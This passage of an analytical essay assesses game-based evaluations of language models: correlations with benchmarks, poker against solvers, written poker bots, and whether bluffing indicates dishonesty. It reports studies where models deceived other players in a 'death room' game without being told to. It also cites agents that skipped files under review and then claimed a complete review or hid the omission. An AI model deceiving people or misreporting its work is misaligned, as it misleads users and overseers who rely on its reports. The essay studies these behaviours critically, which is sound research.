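Hu and colleagues also ranked eight models on their six video games and on 20 established benchmarks, then calculated how closely the rankings matched. Rankings on Sokoban, Tetris and 2048 correlated with those on mathematics and coding tests, and rankings on Ace Attorney correlated with those on language tests. None of the six is a hidden-information card game, so these results do not show which skills poker or Mahjong scores would correlate with.

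Eight models are also too few for firm conclusions. With eight models, the correlation between two rankings must be at least 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Six games and 20 benchmarks make 120 pairs, so about six pairs would pass that threshold by chance even if the game and benchmark rankings were unrelated.

Much of the match between Sokoban and mathematics could also come from one difference between the models that helps with both. Five of the eight models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason at length before answering, and the other three, such as GPT-4o, do not. If the five beat the three on two tests but the order within each group was random, the two rankings would still have an average correlation of 0.71.

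The researchers also modelled each game ranking as a weighted sum of rankings on 20 other benchmarks, which fall into seven groups, including knowledge, physics, mathematics and coding. If each group had its own weight, the sum could fit any eight ranks perfectly. That may be why Candy Crush, a tile-matching game, appears to depend on physics.

Shadarevian and colleagues' study is more relevant because it uses hidden-information games. They compared their ranking from the 50 betting games with that of LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on the six new games combined, compared with 0.72 for LMArena's. After controlling for LMArena, the correlation for their ranking was 0.90, but with only ten models the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 1.00.

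Part of the agreement arises because all three rankings put the same five models in the top half, which alone would produce an average correlation of 0.76. The betting games' advantage over LMArena comes from the order within each half, and mostly from two models. LMArena ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first of the ten and GPT-6 Astra fifth, while the new games put Astra first and Fable fifth. The study suggests that the games measure something people's votes don't. Comparing the games with mathematics or coding tests would better show whether this is distinct from general reasoning ability.

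Model size is a poor substitute for such a comparison. Alrashed and colleagues found what they called a weak correlation, 0.31, between size and success in their card game. With at most 17 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

### Choosing moves, calling a solver and writing a program

Researchers can use the same card game to test different abilities. A model that chooses every move itself has to read the position, estimate what the opponent holds and pick an action, hundreds of times. Its score also reflects careless mistakes and the difficulty models have with choosing at random. When a model can call a solver, as in the ToolPoker system from *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, the score mainly shows whether the model calls the solver correctly and follows its answer.

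In Husky Hold'em Bench, Kumar and colleagues had each model write a poker program in five stages. The programs then played six-player tournaments. Claude 4 Sonnet did best among the models of 2025. The top models' programs mostly played a balanced or aggressive style, while the weaker models' programs played more defensively.

A program can use a random-number generator to bluff with a probability of one third. It can simulate thousands of deals to estimate its chance of winning, and if its code is correct, it never mistakes a heart for a diamond. A model that writes a program to play for it therefore avoids several of the weaknesses that models show when they play directly. But a single bug can affect every hand, and the program cannot respond to an opponent's habit unless its author planned for it.

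The score depends heavily on programming skill. *CodeClash* (2025), a test of software engineering, includes the same poker engine among its challenges and gives models a working codebase with sample players. Shadarevian and colleagues asked three models to write strategy programs for games the researchers had invented, and 4 of Gemma 4's 40 programs were unusable after two attempts. The harness replaced them with a program that always took the first option, so the scores for those 4 don't measure how well Gemma understood the games.

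Writing a good program may not require much understanding of poker either. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) describes a contest in which students had an hour to build a program for a poker variant they had never seen, using AI coding tools. One competitor, Juliana Li, said one could do well without knowing how to play poker. That is one person's impression, and it concerns the students' knowledge, not the AI's. But if an AI system can research, write and test a strategy in an hour, it may be capable of much better poker than its move-by-move score indicates.

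### Does bluffing show a tendency to deceive?

How often a model bluffs in poker is poor evidence of its honesty or dishonesty. A bluff is a legal move that both players expect, and a bet is not a claim about the cards. Never bluffing is a mistake, so even a model that would never lie to a user should bluff, while a model that does lie to users may bluff badly.

In some games, bluffing is closer to lying. In the card game Bluff, players put cards face down and claim that they are all of a certain rank. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses this game because a researcher can check each claim against the cards. A bluff here is a literally false statement, but players are still expected to make them as part of the game.

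Kelly argues that games such as Werewolf let researchers study a model's ability to deceive without real-world harm. The argument is sound for measuring ability, but Werewolf assigns some players a deceptive role, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, designed a game without such roles. Four models in a simulated world each pick one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food. A model alone in a food room gets two points, and two models that share one get a point each. A model that picks the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. Only one model knows which room that is, and it isn't instructed to deceive the others. It can get the maximum score whether or not it warns them.

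Eight models each played the informed role 49 times. GPT-5.6 Terra was deceptive in 6% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were deceptive in all of theirs. The two Claude models usually suggested the death room to another player. Grok usually stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone there, which the researchers also count as deception. Grok's rate would be much lower if deception required a false or misleading statement.

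Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when the prompt told all the players that one of them knew which room was the death room. Telling the informed model that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. The models may have been indifferent to harm, or they may have treated the scenario as a game in which nobody really dies.

One experiment does suggest a link between deception in the game and honesty elsewhere. Casey and colleagues used a method that shifts a model's internal state towards a pattern associated with honest answers, and that had already improved a separate honesty score. It cut Qwen3.6-27B's deception in the game to 0%. Deceiving other players may therefore share some causes with other kinds of dishonesty, at least in this model. It would be useful to know whether the same change also stops the model from bluffing in poker. If it does,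 the method may suppress ordinary strategy along with lying.

False statements in games are also hard to interpret. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which models announced their next move. They broke 44% of their announcements when they had no permission to lie and 65% when they had it. Most often, they announced an attack and then attacked someone else or no one. Some of these players may have changed plans after the announcement. Promising peace and then attacking is better evidence of intent to deceive, and models did that about as often with permission to lie as without it.

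To predict whether a model will mislead people, researchers need to test it on tasks where people rely on what it tells them. Casey and colleagues cite a study that is much closer to this concern than a bluff in poker. AI agents in the study skipped some of the files they had to review, and most of those that did so claimed a complete review or hid the omission.

### Does losing to a solver show weak reasoning?

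Language models now prove major theorems, yet every model with published results against GTO Wizard's solver has lost to it. Some of the losses come from mistakes such as misreading cards, and models have also acted against their own conclusions in other poker games. Those tests involved older models, but similar mistakes could matter in any long task that nobody checks.

Proving a theorem and playing poker test different abilities, though. A model needs to find a proof only once, and it can spend a long time on it, abandon ideas that fail and have a computer check each step. In the solver matches, models had no tools, and every mistake counted immediately. Even so, GPT-5.5 lost an average of only 0.13 big blinds a hand, and a model can lose at that rate even if nearly all its decisions are good.

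Results from smaller games are also evidence that models can reason about hidden cards. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated equilibrium play for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play against it. The five strongest broke even, with an average loss of 0.004 chips a deal and a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to +0.28. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action at least as good as any other against equilibrium play in 99.1% of its scored decisions.

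In another experiment, the prompt included a full description of the opponent's strategy. The researchers scored the models' replies from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best, though luck could push a score slightly above 1. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.98 and 1.02. Without the description, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude 0.71. In games of this size, the strong models could work out an excellent reply once they knew how the opponent played, and they lost more points from not knowing the opponent's habits than from faulty calculation.

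These games are much smaller than no-limit hold'em, and most of the hardest among the 50 were still too large to solve. Even the strongest models rarely randomized their actions as an equilibrium player would. When the researchers repeated prompts in situations that called for randomizing, Astra changed its answer in only 9% of those situations. An ideal opponent could have gained about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra's habits there, but the loss could be greater in a larger game.

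The comparison with theorem proving also mixes different models. The published results against GTO Wizard's solver stop at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while the models behind the recent proofs are mostly newer. To find out whether a model that can prove a major theorem still plays poker badly, researchers would have to test that model at poker, with and without the tools it used for the proof.
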